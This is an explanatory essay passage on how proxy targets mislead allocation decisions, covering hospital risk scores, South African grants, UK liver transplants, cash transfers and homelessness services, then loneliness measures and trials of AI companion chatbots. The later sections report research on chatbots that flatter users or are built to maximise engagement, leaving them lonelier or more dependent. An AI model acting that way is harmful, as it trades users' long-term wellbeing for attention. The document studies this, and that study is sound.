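All three models had respectable predictive accuracy, but the share of Black patients at the top of the list almost doubled between the first model and the last.

In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, a larger and more widely quoted change. But the simulation used the patients' actual conditions, which no hospital knows in advance, so the rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the outcome used to rank patients.

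Doctors made the final decisions about most patients, but they corrected little of the gap. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. The share would have been 18.3% if doctors had picked patients at random within each band of scores, at the rate they actually enrolled them, and 26.9% if they had picked those with the worst predicted health in each band.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It and the researchers then replaced predicted cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper came out, they were working unpaid on a version for a future release. The 84% therefore describes scores recalculated from stored records, not how many patients gained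 a place or recovered.

The choice to predict cost was understandable. The programmes exist partly to save money, cost data were readily available, and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used products by how well they predicted costs. Finding the problem required comparing the scores with an outcome that the software did not predict.

### Bank deposits as a measure of income

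South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant separates people who qualify from those who don't, rather than ranking them, but it has relied on a similarly convenient record. The government launched the grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It pays R370 a month, about $23, little more than half the food poverty line. New regulations in April 2022 restricted applications to the internet, and in many cases officials treated the results of automated checks of bank accounts and government databases as final.

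Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains how the bank check went wrong. One test for income was whether an applicant had received any deposit. The deposit could have been a temporary loan or money the applicant was holding for somebody else. The appeals process was also online only, so people had few ways to explain where a deposit came from.

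The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government estimated the target group at about 18.3 million. These figures do not measure how many refusals were mistakes, because the rules also changed. The fall also let the government cut the grant's budget by billions of rands, so anyone who judged the system by its cost would have seen an improvement.

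In July 2023 the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants began a court case. The High Court ruled in January 2025 that several of the regulations were unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It also held that the online-only process affected the rights to equality and social security. Wits University notes that automated decisions are not unlawful in themselves. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal set the hearing for 25 August 2026.

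### Three applicants and one place

Even if the hospital could measure illness perfectly and the grant agency could measure income perfectly, each would still have to decide whether present need should determine who gets help. Suppose a charity has three applicants for one place on a support programme. It measures wellbeing from 0 to 100 and, unlike any real charity, knows exactly how each applicant would fare.

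| Applicant | Wellbeing now | In a year without help | In a year with help | Effect of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 65 | 75 | +10 |
| Ben | 50 | 15 | 20 | +5 |
| Cleo | 40 | 35 | 70 | +35 |

Ana has just come home from a serious operation and will mostly recover on her own. Ben is coping, but he has a progressive illness that the programme can do little about. Cleo has been unable to move on since she lost her job, and the programme would help her do so.

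The charity picks Ana if it looks for the worst present state, Ben if it looks for the worst predicted state without help, and Cleo if it looks for the largest effect of help. None of these choices involves a prediction error.

The three applicants' wellbeing after a year would add up to 115 if nobody got the place, 125 if Ana got it, 120 if Ben did and 150 if Cleo did. This is a strong argument for Cleo, but some people think that a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. They could still prefer Ben, who faces the worst year of the three. Since Cleo would gain seven times as much as Ben, they would have to value each point for Ben more than seven times as much as a point for Cleo.

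The targets also require different information. The charity can measure applicants' present state. It can use the records of similar people who got no help to predict how applicants would fare without it. The effect of help is harder to estimate, because the charity can't observe the same person both with and without it. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, which show the average effect and, if they are large enough, how it varies between kinds of people. Estimates for individuals remain rough, so a charity that selects on them is open to regressional failure.

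Organisations often avoid this difficulty by assuming that the people in greatest need gain the most from help. The American hospitals made this assumption, and ranking patients by illness instead of cost did not test it. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) uses a model in which a version of the assumption holds. Welfare w runs from 0 to 1, and help raises it by a fixed amount δ, up to the maximum of 1, so a person gains min(1, w + δ) − w. If δ is 0.2, people at 0.1 and 0.6 both gain 0.2, while someone at 0.9 gains only 0.1.

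In this model, helping the worst-off first produces the largest possible total gain, but so does helping anyone else below 0.8. Identifying the very worst-off therefore adds nothing to the total. If 30% of people are above 0.8 and there are enough people below it to fill every place, choosing names at random loses at most 30% of the achievable gain. The model is a better fit for a vaccine that works equally well in almost everyone than for Ana, Ben and Cleo, whose gains differ by a factor of seven.

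### Days of life from a donated liver

The United Kingdom uses the predicted benefit of a transplant to decide which patients are offered donated livers. The scheme began on 20 March 2018, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021). It mainly covers livers from brain-dead donors. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped still go to transplant centres rather than to named patients.

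The scheme ranks patients by a Transplant Benefit Score. An older score, UKELD, measures how severe a patient's liver disease is. The newer one draws on the patient's age, blood tests and time on the list and also on features of the donor, as PSC Support, a charity for people with a disease of the bile ducts, told patients when the scheme began. The score is, in effect, a subtraction:

Benefit = expected days alive in the next five years with the transplant − expected days alive in the next five years without it

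If S₁(t) is the probability that a patient is still alive t years after a transplant, and S₀(t) is the same probability without one, the benefit is the area between the two curves from t = 0 to t = 5. It cannot exceed five years, or about 1,826 days.

Records of patients whom the Edinburgh transplant unit assessed between 2002 and 2023, combined with synthetic data, show how the score treats different ages:

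| Median prediction | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups had equally severe disease, but the older patients' median score was almost twice as high. The score predicts that, without a transplant, younger patients would survive much longer than older ones, and its five-year limit excludes the decades they might live with a transplant.

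In a hypothetical case, a woman of 30 would live for 3 years without a transplant and 33 with one, while a man of 65 would live for 1 year without and 13 with. The transplant would add 30 years to her life and 12 to his, but only 2 of her added years and 4 of his fall within the five-year limit, so the liver goes to him. A longer limit would count more of her gain but rest on less evidence, because few records cover patients for decades.

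The prediction of 861 days may also be wrong. Many patients leave the waiting list because they get a liver, so the records contain little about how long they would have lived without one. If doctors tend to transplant patients just as they start to deteriorate, those who remain on the list will look healthier than they would if nobody had a transplant. Statistical methods can only partly correct for this.

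The website agediscrimination.info reported in August 2023 that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it has to make difficult choices and uses the system to save as many lives as possible. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) supports that defence. It found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years, that survival after transplants did not worsen, and that death rates on the list evened out across ages.

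These gains are real, but they are the kind that a short time limit is best at producing, because a score that favours people who are likely to die soon will reduce deaths in the next two years. Those figures may not include a younger patient who waits longer, gets sicker and loses 15 years of later life. The American and Eurotransplant programmes, which rank patients by the severity of their disease, show no such preference by age.

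Doctors have raised a similar concern about patients with liver cancer, whose scores come from separate models. Some of these patients have livers that still work fairly well, so the benefit counted in their scores, which covers only five years, may be small. Allen and colleagues say that the scheme's monitoring includes investigating signs that some patients may be at a disadvantage.

NHS Blood and Transplant has revised the score several times. When staff tried to update its estimates, they got some unexpected results, which they traced partly to the year of registration used as the model's baseline. In 2021, the organisation agreed to replace that baseline, the earliest year, with the latest group, from 2013 to 2016. The updated estimates came into use on 4 October 2022. On 23 May 2023, after discussion in its advisory group, it set the factor for whether a patient was in hospital to zero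 in the non-cancer models. Because this factor was statistically significant, the decision was a judgment about how to use the prediction as well as about its accuracy. All these revisions concern how the score predicts survival, not the length of time the prediction covers.

### Poverty and the effect of cash

Anti-poverty programmes usually target the poorest households, and there is unusually good evidence on whether those households gain the most. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each, or three-quarters of an average household's yearly spending, to households with thatched roofs in rural villages in western Kenya. Researchers chose the villages at random, so they could compare recipients with similar households in villages that got nothing. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 4,749 of these households.

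They suppose that a planner wants to maximise the sum of W(Y + T × Δ) over all households. Y is what a household would consume without the money, Δ is what the money would add, and T is 1 if the household gets it and 0 if not. The function W converts consumption into welfare. It rises with consumption but may flatten, so that an extra shilling adds more welfare in a poorer household. When the gains are small, giving a household the money raises welfare by roughly W′(Y) × Δ, which is the value of one extra shilling to that household times the number of extra shillings. Choosing only the poorest households takes account of Y but not Δ.

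Haushofer and colleagues predicted both quantities from 16 facts of the kind officials already collect, such as household size and major assets. They used random forests, a method that averages many decision trees, and classified each household with models trained without its results. They then compared the half of households with the lowest predicted consumption per person with the half that had the largest predicted gain.

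Without the transfer, the poorest half consumed 31% less per person than the average household, while the half with the largest gains consumed 25% more. But the transfer raised household consumption by 64% more in the high-gain half than in the poorest half. Household size was by far the strongest predictor of both consumption without the transfer and the gain from it. Larger households were better off per person and gained more, perhaps because a family with several working-age adults can spare one of them to start a business.

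Which half the planner should choose depends on how quickly W flattens. Haushofer and colleagues express this through a gamble with an even chance of paying $100 or nothing. Someone who cares only about the average would value it at $50, and a lower value implies a stronger preference for helping the poor. The planner would choose the poorest half over the high-gain half only if they valued the gamble at less than about $36. Laboratory estimates from Nairobi imply a value of about $49. Even at $33, a planner free to choose any mix of households would give between 41% and 64% of the transfers to households outside the poorest half, depending on the outcome. In the published version of the paper (2025), Haushofer and colleagues conclude that targeting deprivation alone is unattractive in this setting unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

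The result depends partly on which outcome is measured. On an index of food security, built from questions such as how often family members skipped meals, the poorest half gained as much as the high-gain half. On total household spending on food, the high-gain half gained about twice as much as the poorest half. Every household got the same sum, so larger families received less per person, which lowered their gains on the index.

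The method used to predict the gains also matters. When Haushofer and colleagues selected households with ordinary linear regression, the predicted gains were about two and a half times those from random forests, but the selected households actually gained 20% less than those selected with random forests.

The households in this study were all fairly poor, so the study does not support moving money from poor people to rich ones. The surveys covered less than three years. Haushofer and colleagues warn that some disadvantaged groups, including households headed by widows, gained less from the money, and that directing help to those who gain most could deepen such inequalities. The gains are measured in shillings, so the function W has to relate them to welfare, and it may do this poorly for a widow who spends the money on a quieter old age.

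### Matching homeless households to services

A homelessness service offers several types of help, so it must decide who gets help and which type. Kube, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, studied a large American metropolitan area with four types of help: emergency shelter, transitional housing with intensive support, rent assistance and short-term help to prevent homelessness. The outcome they used was whether a household asked for help again within two years.

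In the raw records, about 43% of households that went to a shelter asked for help again, compared with 14% of those that got preventive help. This comparison is misleading because caseworkers sent different households to each service. Kube and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to predict how each household would fare in each service. In the largest group of households for which the model ranked the services in the same order, the average predicted risk of asking for help again was 32% in a shelter and 21% with prevention, a gap of 11 percentage points compared with 29 in the records. This adjusted gap is reliable only if the records contain everything important that caseworkers considered.

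The researchers' program minimises the sum of pᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, where pᵢⱼ is the predicted risk for household i in service j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the household gets that service and 0 otherwise. Every household must get exactly one service, and no service may take more households in a week than it actually took that week.

Suppose there is one place in transitional housing and one in a shelter. The first household's risk of returning to homelessness would be 25% in transitional housing and 40% in the shelter, and the second's would be 15% and 20%. Giving the first household the transitional place leads to 0.45 expected returns to homelessness, while giving it to the second leads to 0.55. If the second household had the transitional place under the old system, the better allocation would move it to the shelter and raise its risk by 5 percentage points.

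The researchers ran the program on 10,043 households over 166 weeks. The model predicted 2,855 returns under the actual allocation, close to the true figure of 2,765. Under the new allocation it predicted 2,611, which is 244 fewer, or about 8.5%. Kube and colleagues give the improvement as 5.57% because they compare the new prediction with the true figure instead of with the model's prediction for the actual allocation. The predicted risk fell for 35% of households, stayed the same for 44% and rose for 21%.

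*Allocating Interventions Based on Predicted Outcomes*, an earlier analysis by Kube, Das and Fowler (2019), predicted far larger effects, with the share of households returning falling from 43% to 32% and as many households worse off as better off. The later study covered almost twice as many households and accounted for the many that could not get preventive help. A rule protecting every household from a rise in risk of more than 5 percentage points removed roughly half of the predicted improvement in the 2019 study but very little in the 2023 study. Nobody has tested either allocation on real households, and the difference between the studies' results is a reason for caution about both.

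Repeat calls are an imperfect measure of housing stability. A household that does not call again may have settled into a home, but it may also have moved to another city, crowded in with relatives or given up on the service.

### Greatest need, best outcome, most value added, or a lottery

Institutions faced these choices long before they had software. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, draws on the political philosopher Jon Elster, who studied how bodies such as transplant committees and draft boards distribute scarce goods and burdens. Elster called the subject *local justice*, because each institution works out principles for its own field. Four of these principles give different answers to the charity's problem:

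| Principle | Basis of the choice | Who gets the charity's place | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest need | Lowest wellbeing before help | Ana | American homelessness services, many organ waiting lists |
| Best outcome | Highest wellbeing after help | Ana | Selective public schools |
| Most value added | Largest effect of help | Cleo | Battlefield medicine, shortages of ventilators |
| Lottery | Chance | Any of the three | Military drafts, some school places |

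If the charity defines need by the future instead of the present, greatest need picks Ben.

Giving priority to the greatest need can be justified even when it doesn't do the most good. Das notes that transplanting healthier patients earlier might improve overall results, but passing over the sickest would leave people feeling that society could abandon them too. That feeling harms everyone, including people who never need a transplant, and a count of survivors omits it. Need is also easier to check and explain than a predicted effect. The principle is least convincing in cases like Ben's, where the help hardly works.

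Choosing the applicants likely to have the best outcomes makes sense when the result matters to other people, as in training surgeons, or when a failure would destroy something irreplaceable. Its success is also easy to measure, because the institution only has to observe how its clients fare. But it is a weak way to improve applicants' welfare, which is why the invented council did less good when it gave its flats to the tenants most likely to stay.

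Value added is the only one of the four that directly measures what the help changes. It is most justified when effects vary greatly, good trials have measured them and delay is deadly. Battlefield doctors, for example, pass over soldiers who will recover without help and those nobody can save. Das cites work with Nguyen and Garnett which found that this principle often reduces total welfare less than putting the most vulnerable first, which may help explain why people accept it in emergencies. Its main drawback is that it counts earlier disadvantages, such as a lack of schooling or credit, against people when those disadvantages limit how much they gain from help.

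A lottery gives everyone the same chance and spares officials from judging who deserves help. In the 1960s, a Seattle committee choosing who would get kidney dialysis relied heavily on applicants' social worth and economic status, which a lottery would have prevented. Lotteries also create the evidence needed to apply the value-added principle, because winners and losers differ only by chance. For example, researchers could predict which cities suit which refugee families because officials had earlier placed families at random. The drawback is that a lottery may give the place to Ana or Ben when Cleo would have gained far more.

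When a good can be divided, people may prefer sharing it to choosing who gets it. The International Food Policy Research Institute's *Who gets what?* (2026) describes an experiment in which leaders in 180 Ethiopian communities distributed social assistance. When the researchers cut the budget, the leaders made the payments smaller and kept most households on the list. Leaders with more freedom over the criteria also reached more of the poorer and conflict-affected households that fixed rules tended to miss. A government can often choose between a few large grants and many small ones, whereas a transplant service can't divide a liver among everyone on its waiting list.

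A principle that is fair within one institution can produce unfair results across several. If a cash programme, a training scheme and a lender all choose the applicants who will gain most, the same widow may come last on all three lists. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that a government could give cash to the households that can use it best while running other programmes to remove the barriers that hold the poorest back. This requires someone to track the people each programme turns away.

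## Loneliness as the target

Psychologists usually define *loneliness* as the distress people feel when their relationships fall short of what they want. *Social isolation* means having few contacts, which an outsider can count. A widower who sees his daughter every Sunday and wants no other company is isolated but may not be lonely, while a student in a crowded hall of residence can be lonely. A 2023 report by the US Surgeon General linked loneliness to heart disease, dementia, stroke and early death, and Japan and the United Kingdom have appointed ministers for loneliness, as Pereira (2025) notes in *In the News*.

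### How researchers score loneliness

The UCLA Loneliness Scale has 20 questions about how often a person feels, for example, left out or close to other people. Each answer scores from 1 to 4, with higher scores for lonelier answers, so the total runs from 20 to 80. A three-question version asks how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the registered plan for a trial, describes scoring these answers as 1 for "hardly ever/never", 2 for "some of the time" and 3 for "often", which gives a total from 3 to 9.

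European surveys often use a scale by the Dutch sociologist Jenny de Jong Gierveld, which has a short form with six statements. Three concern emotional loneliness, the lack of a close bond, and include "I miss having people around". The other three concern social loneliness, the lack of a wider circle, and include "There are plenty of people I can rely on when I have problems". People answer "yes", "more or less" or "no" to each statement. They score one point for each answer that suggests loneliness and for each "more or less", so the total runs from 0 to 6.

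Both scales are meant to measure the gap between what people want and what they have, which can narrow because they have more or because they want less. Suppose Rosa, who is 74, often lacks companionship and sometimes feels left out and isolated, which gives her 7 on the short UCLA scale. A year later she scores 5. She may have made two friends at a lunch club. She may have stopped expecting her son to ring, or started watching television until she falls asleep, so that she thinks less about being alone. Or she may talk to a chatbot every evening and count that as company. Her score is the same in each case, but only the friends from the lunch club would notice if she fell ill.

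Counting contacts would distinguish the lunch club from the other changes, but it would not show that those changes are bad for her. Someone who has accepted a quieter life may be happier for it, and desire theories of welfare treat that as a gain. Lowering a client's expectations is usually cheaper than finding her friends, though, and a service that reports only the score would get the same credit for either.

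An average loneliness score can also fall when nobody has changed. If 20 of a charity's 100 clients score 9 and the other 80 score 5, the average is 5.8. If half of the loneliest clients ignore the next survey, it drops to 5.4. Long studies of chatbot users often lose a much larger share of their participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot characters, and only 439 answered again about a year later. The researchers used a statistical correction, but such corrections rely on assumptions about the people who left.

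### Relief in minutes and days

An *AI companion* is a chatbot that people use as a friend, partner or confidant. Some companies build chatbots for this purpose, and people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT this way.

Some of the clearest evidence that companions help comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a set of studies by Julian De Freitas and colleagues. In one experiment, people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes. Knowledge at Wharton reports that a chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect on loneliness and that a helpful but unemotional one had a small effect. One that was helpful, empathetic and upbeat reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did.

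In a further experiment, participants had such a conversation every day for a week. Their loneliness averaged 36.6 before a conversation and about 29 after it, a bigger drop than they had predicted. The drop generally shrank over the week. Loneliness also fell gradually in a control group that only answered the daily questions, and De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the check-ins themselves may have seemed caring.

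The relief is real, but asking people how lonely they feel just before and just after a chat does not distinguish comfort or distraction from a new friendship. Longer trials are a better way to tell whether anything else in their lives has changed.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They measured loneliness with an eight-item UCLA scale and, separately, how much people socialised.

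Over the four weeks, loneliness fell very slightly across the groups, and so did socialising. Every group used the chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

The random assignment does allow comparisons between kinds of chatbot and kinds of conversation. After controlling for time spent chatting, people who used voice ended up slightly less lonely than people who used text, and people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who could choose their own. But the assigned format also affected how long people talked, from an average of 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the expressive voice. Comparing only people who talked for the same length of time therefore undoes some of the randomisation. The abstract of another version of the paper, *How AI and Human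 Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from the experimental conditions.

The trial also found that people who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more at the end, even after allowing for their scores at the start. This is a correlation, since participants decided how far to go beyond the required five minutes a day. Their average daily use ranged from one minute to 28. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, but a bad month could also have led to both loneliness and long conversations.

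In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to change how much it tried to build a relationship with the user. They then assigned 2,028 British adults to different settings for four weeks of short weekday conversations. At first, users rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points higher for engagement, on a 100-point scale, than the colder ones. By the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points. Yet people with the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were keener to seek AI companionship in future.

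After a month, a combined measure of loneliness and social connectedness differed by only 0.04 standard deviations between the warmer and colder versions (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). A developer who chose between them by how people rated a first conversation would pick the warmer one and leave users no better connected, which is proxy failure in the strict sense. The comparison does not show how either version compares with having no AI.

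Results from trials that compare a chatbot with another activity have varied with the activity. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with a chatbot or play word games daily for three weeks. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants were equally lonely in both groups, and the word games were more habit-forming.

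At the University of British Columbia, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a random fellow student, chatting with an AI "friend" called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, and talking to Sam improved students' mood more than journaling did. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that the students who talked to Sam missed the chance to give support as well as receive it.

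In the largest trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, and compared them with a control group that carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts the sample at 12,365. Participants found the conversations pleasant, but became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives than the control group, and ate more dinners alone.

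Fréget and colleagues calculated in their plan that 8,000 people would be enough to detect a difference as small as 0.06 standard deviations, so the direction of the results is more certain than their importance to any one person. The control group did not spend time each day on their private troubles in another way, such as by keeping a diary. Fréget suggests that some conversations may prolong rumination, but a diary might do the same. Participants were also following instructions, and *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, the title of a 2026 report on a 28-day trial of daily ChatGPT conversations, suggests that results from assigned conversations may not apply to people who seek out such conversations.

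Some AI products appear to reduce loneliness slightly. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a wellbeing programme at several institutions over six weeks and found small improvements in loneliness and belonging compared with a control group.

### Longer use, and giving it up

In the longest intervention, Chinese students with severe loneliness used Replika, a companion app. Hedrih (2025) reports in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* that they were less lonely after one, three and five months. People chosen for extreme scores tend to score closer to average the next time anyway, so the more useful finding is that loneliness fell further among students who used the app than among those who did not.

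Longer studies have followed people who chose for themselves how much to use chatbots. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. According to PsyPost, people who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and increased use was followed by more isolation. But that result came from a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, while chatbot use did not significantly predict later connection. An evaluator could therefore report either harm or no clear effect from the same survey, depending on which measure they used.

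*Living with AI Companions*, the Character.AI study that lost most of its participants, found that sustained use of chatbots for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, partly because users interacted less with other people. One possible reason is that chatbots change what people expect from each other. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,400 American adults, some of whom discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot that flattered them. If Rosa gets used to a companion that always agrees with her, her friends at the lunch club may seem like hard work, and the gap between the company she wants and the company she has will widen even if she sees as many people as before.

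The newest trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, with a browser extension blocking access. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the trial, when everyone was free to use AI again. The 14-day group also saw people in person more often and felt better supported. Their mood and general wellbeing did not change measurably.

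These participants had mostly used ChatGPT for practical purposes, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. During the break, some of them asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead. A person who can get a recipe from an assistant has one less reason to call their mother. Any measure of how well an assistant answers questions leaves out the value of that call.

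Attrition is the trial's main weakness. In the 14-day group, 86% of participants completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group, perhaps because full compliance earned $80 in the longer condition and $5.71 in the shorter one. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for the uneven dropout. Participants also knew which group they were in, which can bias how they report their feelings. Even if the estimate is accurate, the effect is small, and the researchers do not recommend giving up AI.

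### Two simulations of comfort

Few trials last long enough to show whether short-term relief leads to later harm. Adorno, Moharir and Kandala explore this possibility with a simulation in *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. The simulated user's loneliness drifts over time, and repeated short-term comfort adds to accumulated harm. One software agent learns to maximise engagement and another to maximise long-term wellbeing. The engagement agent settles on immediate relief and leaves the user's underlying state no better.

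An invented version with simple numbers shows how this can happen. Let L be loneliness on a scale from 0 to 10, starting at 6, and H the hidden harm, starting at 0. Each week, loneliness changes as follows:

new L = old L + 0.5 + H − relief

The 0.5 is the weekly drift. An agent that comforts the user provides relief of 2 each week but adds 0.25 to H. If it instead spends the time helping the user meet people, it provides relief of only 0.75 but adds nothing to H.

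| Week | Loneliness with comfort | Hidden harm with comfort | Loneliness with introductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 14 | 7.75 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

A trial of four or eight weeks would strongly favour comfort. The two approaches are level at week 11, and by week 14 the comforted user is lonelier than at the start.

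The reversal follows from the assumption that harm builds up and never fades. If at least a sixth of it faded each week, H could not rise above 1.5, and the comforted user's loneliness would never start to rise again. A simulation like this therefore cannot show that companions do harm in the long run, but it does show that researchers need to measure how long any harm lasts and that a four-week trial is too short to do so.

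Lehman (2023), in *Machine Love*, separates engagement from welfare in another way. The simulated person lives on a grid and has five needs, which follow the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy: bodily needs, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation, or realising one's potential. The simulation runs by these rules:

1. The person starts with every need unmet and explores at random.
2. At each step, all five levels of satisfaction fall by a fixed amount.
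3. The person attends to the lowest need in the hierarchy that is below its threshold.
4. Some squares meet a need. Each has a *salience*, or attractiveness, and a *replenishment rate*, the speed at which it satisfies the need.
5. The person stays on such a square until the need is full or a more basic one becomes urgent.
6. The person remembers the squares and later returns to the most salient one for the current need.

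In what Lehman calls the supportive environment, salience is proportional to replenishment, so the most attractive squares are also the most nourishing. Time spent on a square therefore correlates with progress up the hierarchy. The adversarial environment adds belonging squares that are more attractive but replenish more slowly. These represent products that companies have designed to hold attention.

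Suppose belonging is 20 points short and falls by 1 at every step. On an ordinary square that restores 5 points per step, the person gains a net 4 and leaves after 5 steps. On a more salient square that restores only 2, the net gain is 1, so filling the need takes 20 steps. Meanwhile hunger and danger grow, and the person may have to leave before belonging is full. Anyone measuring engagement would see visits up to four times as long, while the person rarely reaches esteem.

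Lehman presents Maslow's hierarchy as a richer model than one in which people's choices always reveal what is good for them, not as literally true. The split between engagement and flourishing comes from assuming that a designer can make a square attractive without making it nourishing, and that the person never learns to avoid it. The British trial gives some support to both assumptions. Users tired of the relationship-seeking chatbots, as someone who learns would, but 23% of all participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less.

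### Facebook's count of meaningful interactions

In 2018, Facebook tried to build a measure of social connection into a system that served billions of people. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* reconstructs how the company did this. Research had suggested that passively scrolling through posts could make people feel worse, while interacting with people they cared about could help. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, therefore told product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions". The company asked a panel of thousands of users which content had been most meaningful to them, built a model to predict meaningful interactions and ranked posts partly by the model's predictions.

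Facebook's ranking was several proxies removed from its goal of wellbeing. It used active use as a proxy for wellbeing, interactions that people called meaningful as a proxy for active use, and the model's predictions as a proxy for people's own reports. Facebook did give up some engagement, estimating that a related change to its video service cut the time people spent on the site by 5%, or 50 million hours a day. But Partnership on AI points out that the company published no evaluation of whether people's wellbeing improved.

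In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported on internal Facebook documents about the formula. One version gave a like 1 point, a reshare 5 and a substantial comment 30, so an argument between strangers could earn more points than a photograph that a grandmother enjoyed but did not comment on. People comment on and reshare posts that make them angry, and Facebook's researchers had warned that the change was rewarding outrage. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had made their messages more negative in response.

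### Whether relief is enough

The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in the New Yorker in July 2025 that loneliness is useful because it hurts. As Pereira summarises the essay, the feeling pushes people to text a friend, turn up for brunch and make more effort with the people already in their lives, such as by managing their tempers and taking an interest in others. A companion that removes the pain may also remove the reason to do any of this. On Bloom's view, a lower loneliness score could mean a person is worse off, even if they feel better.

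The argument depends on the person being able to act on the signal. A student surrounded by potential friends usually can, but a housebound man of 90 whose friends have died may not be able to, and for him the pain serves little purpose. Bloom accepts that companions may benefit elderly people and people with cognitive impairments.

Other critics doubt that a companion chatbot supplies what lonely people lack. The philosopher Kerrin Jacobs, writing about "digital loneliness" in 2024, focuses on recognition, the experience of mattering to somebody else. A chatbot can produce words of recognition, but no person means them. James Muldoon and Jul Parke call an attachment "cruel companionship" when it promises intimacy but helps keep the user lonely, and they blame the companies that earn money from it. If these critics are right, the loneliness score and the company's revenue could both improve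 while the user's need for recognition goes unmet.

Some reply that many people would otherwise have no company at all. In an essay in To Vima, a researcher who has studied companion apps argues that people who use them to beat loneliness mostly get the result they want. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist whom Osmonbekov quotes, thinks a chatbot cannot replace the richness of human relationships, "but it's not nothing". Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the study of first-year students, cautions that students have many chances to meet people and that companions might be valuable to more isolated people.

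There is less evidence about the people for whom this reply is strongest. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a meta-analysis, found only three randomised trials on loneliness, with 190 participants in total. On average, loneliness fell by 0.67 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so the result is compatible with large benefit or serious harm. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older people living alone, in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely after two months. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot with nearly 1,000 older adults that also reported a decline in loneliness. Neither result shows how the same people would have fared without the device.

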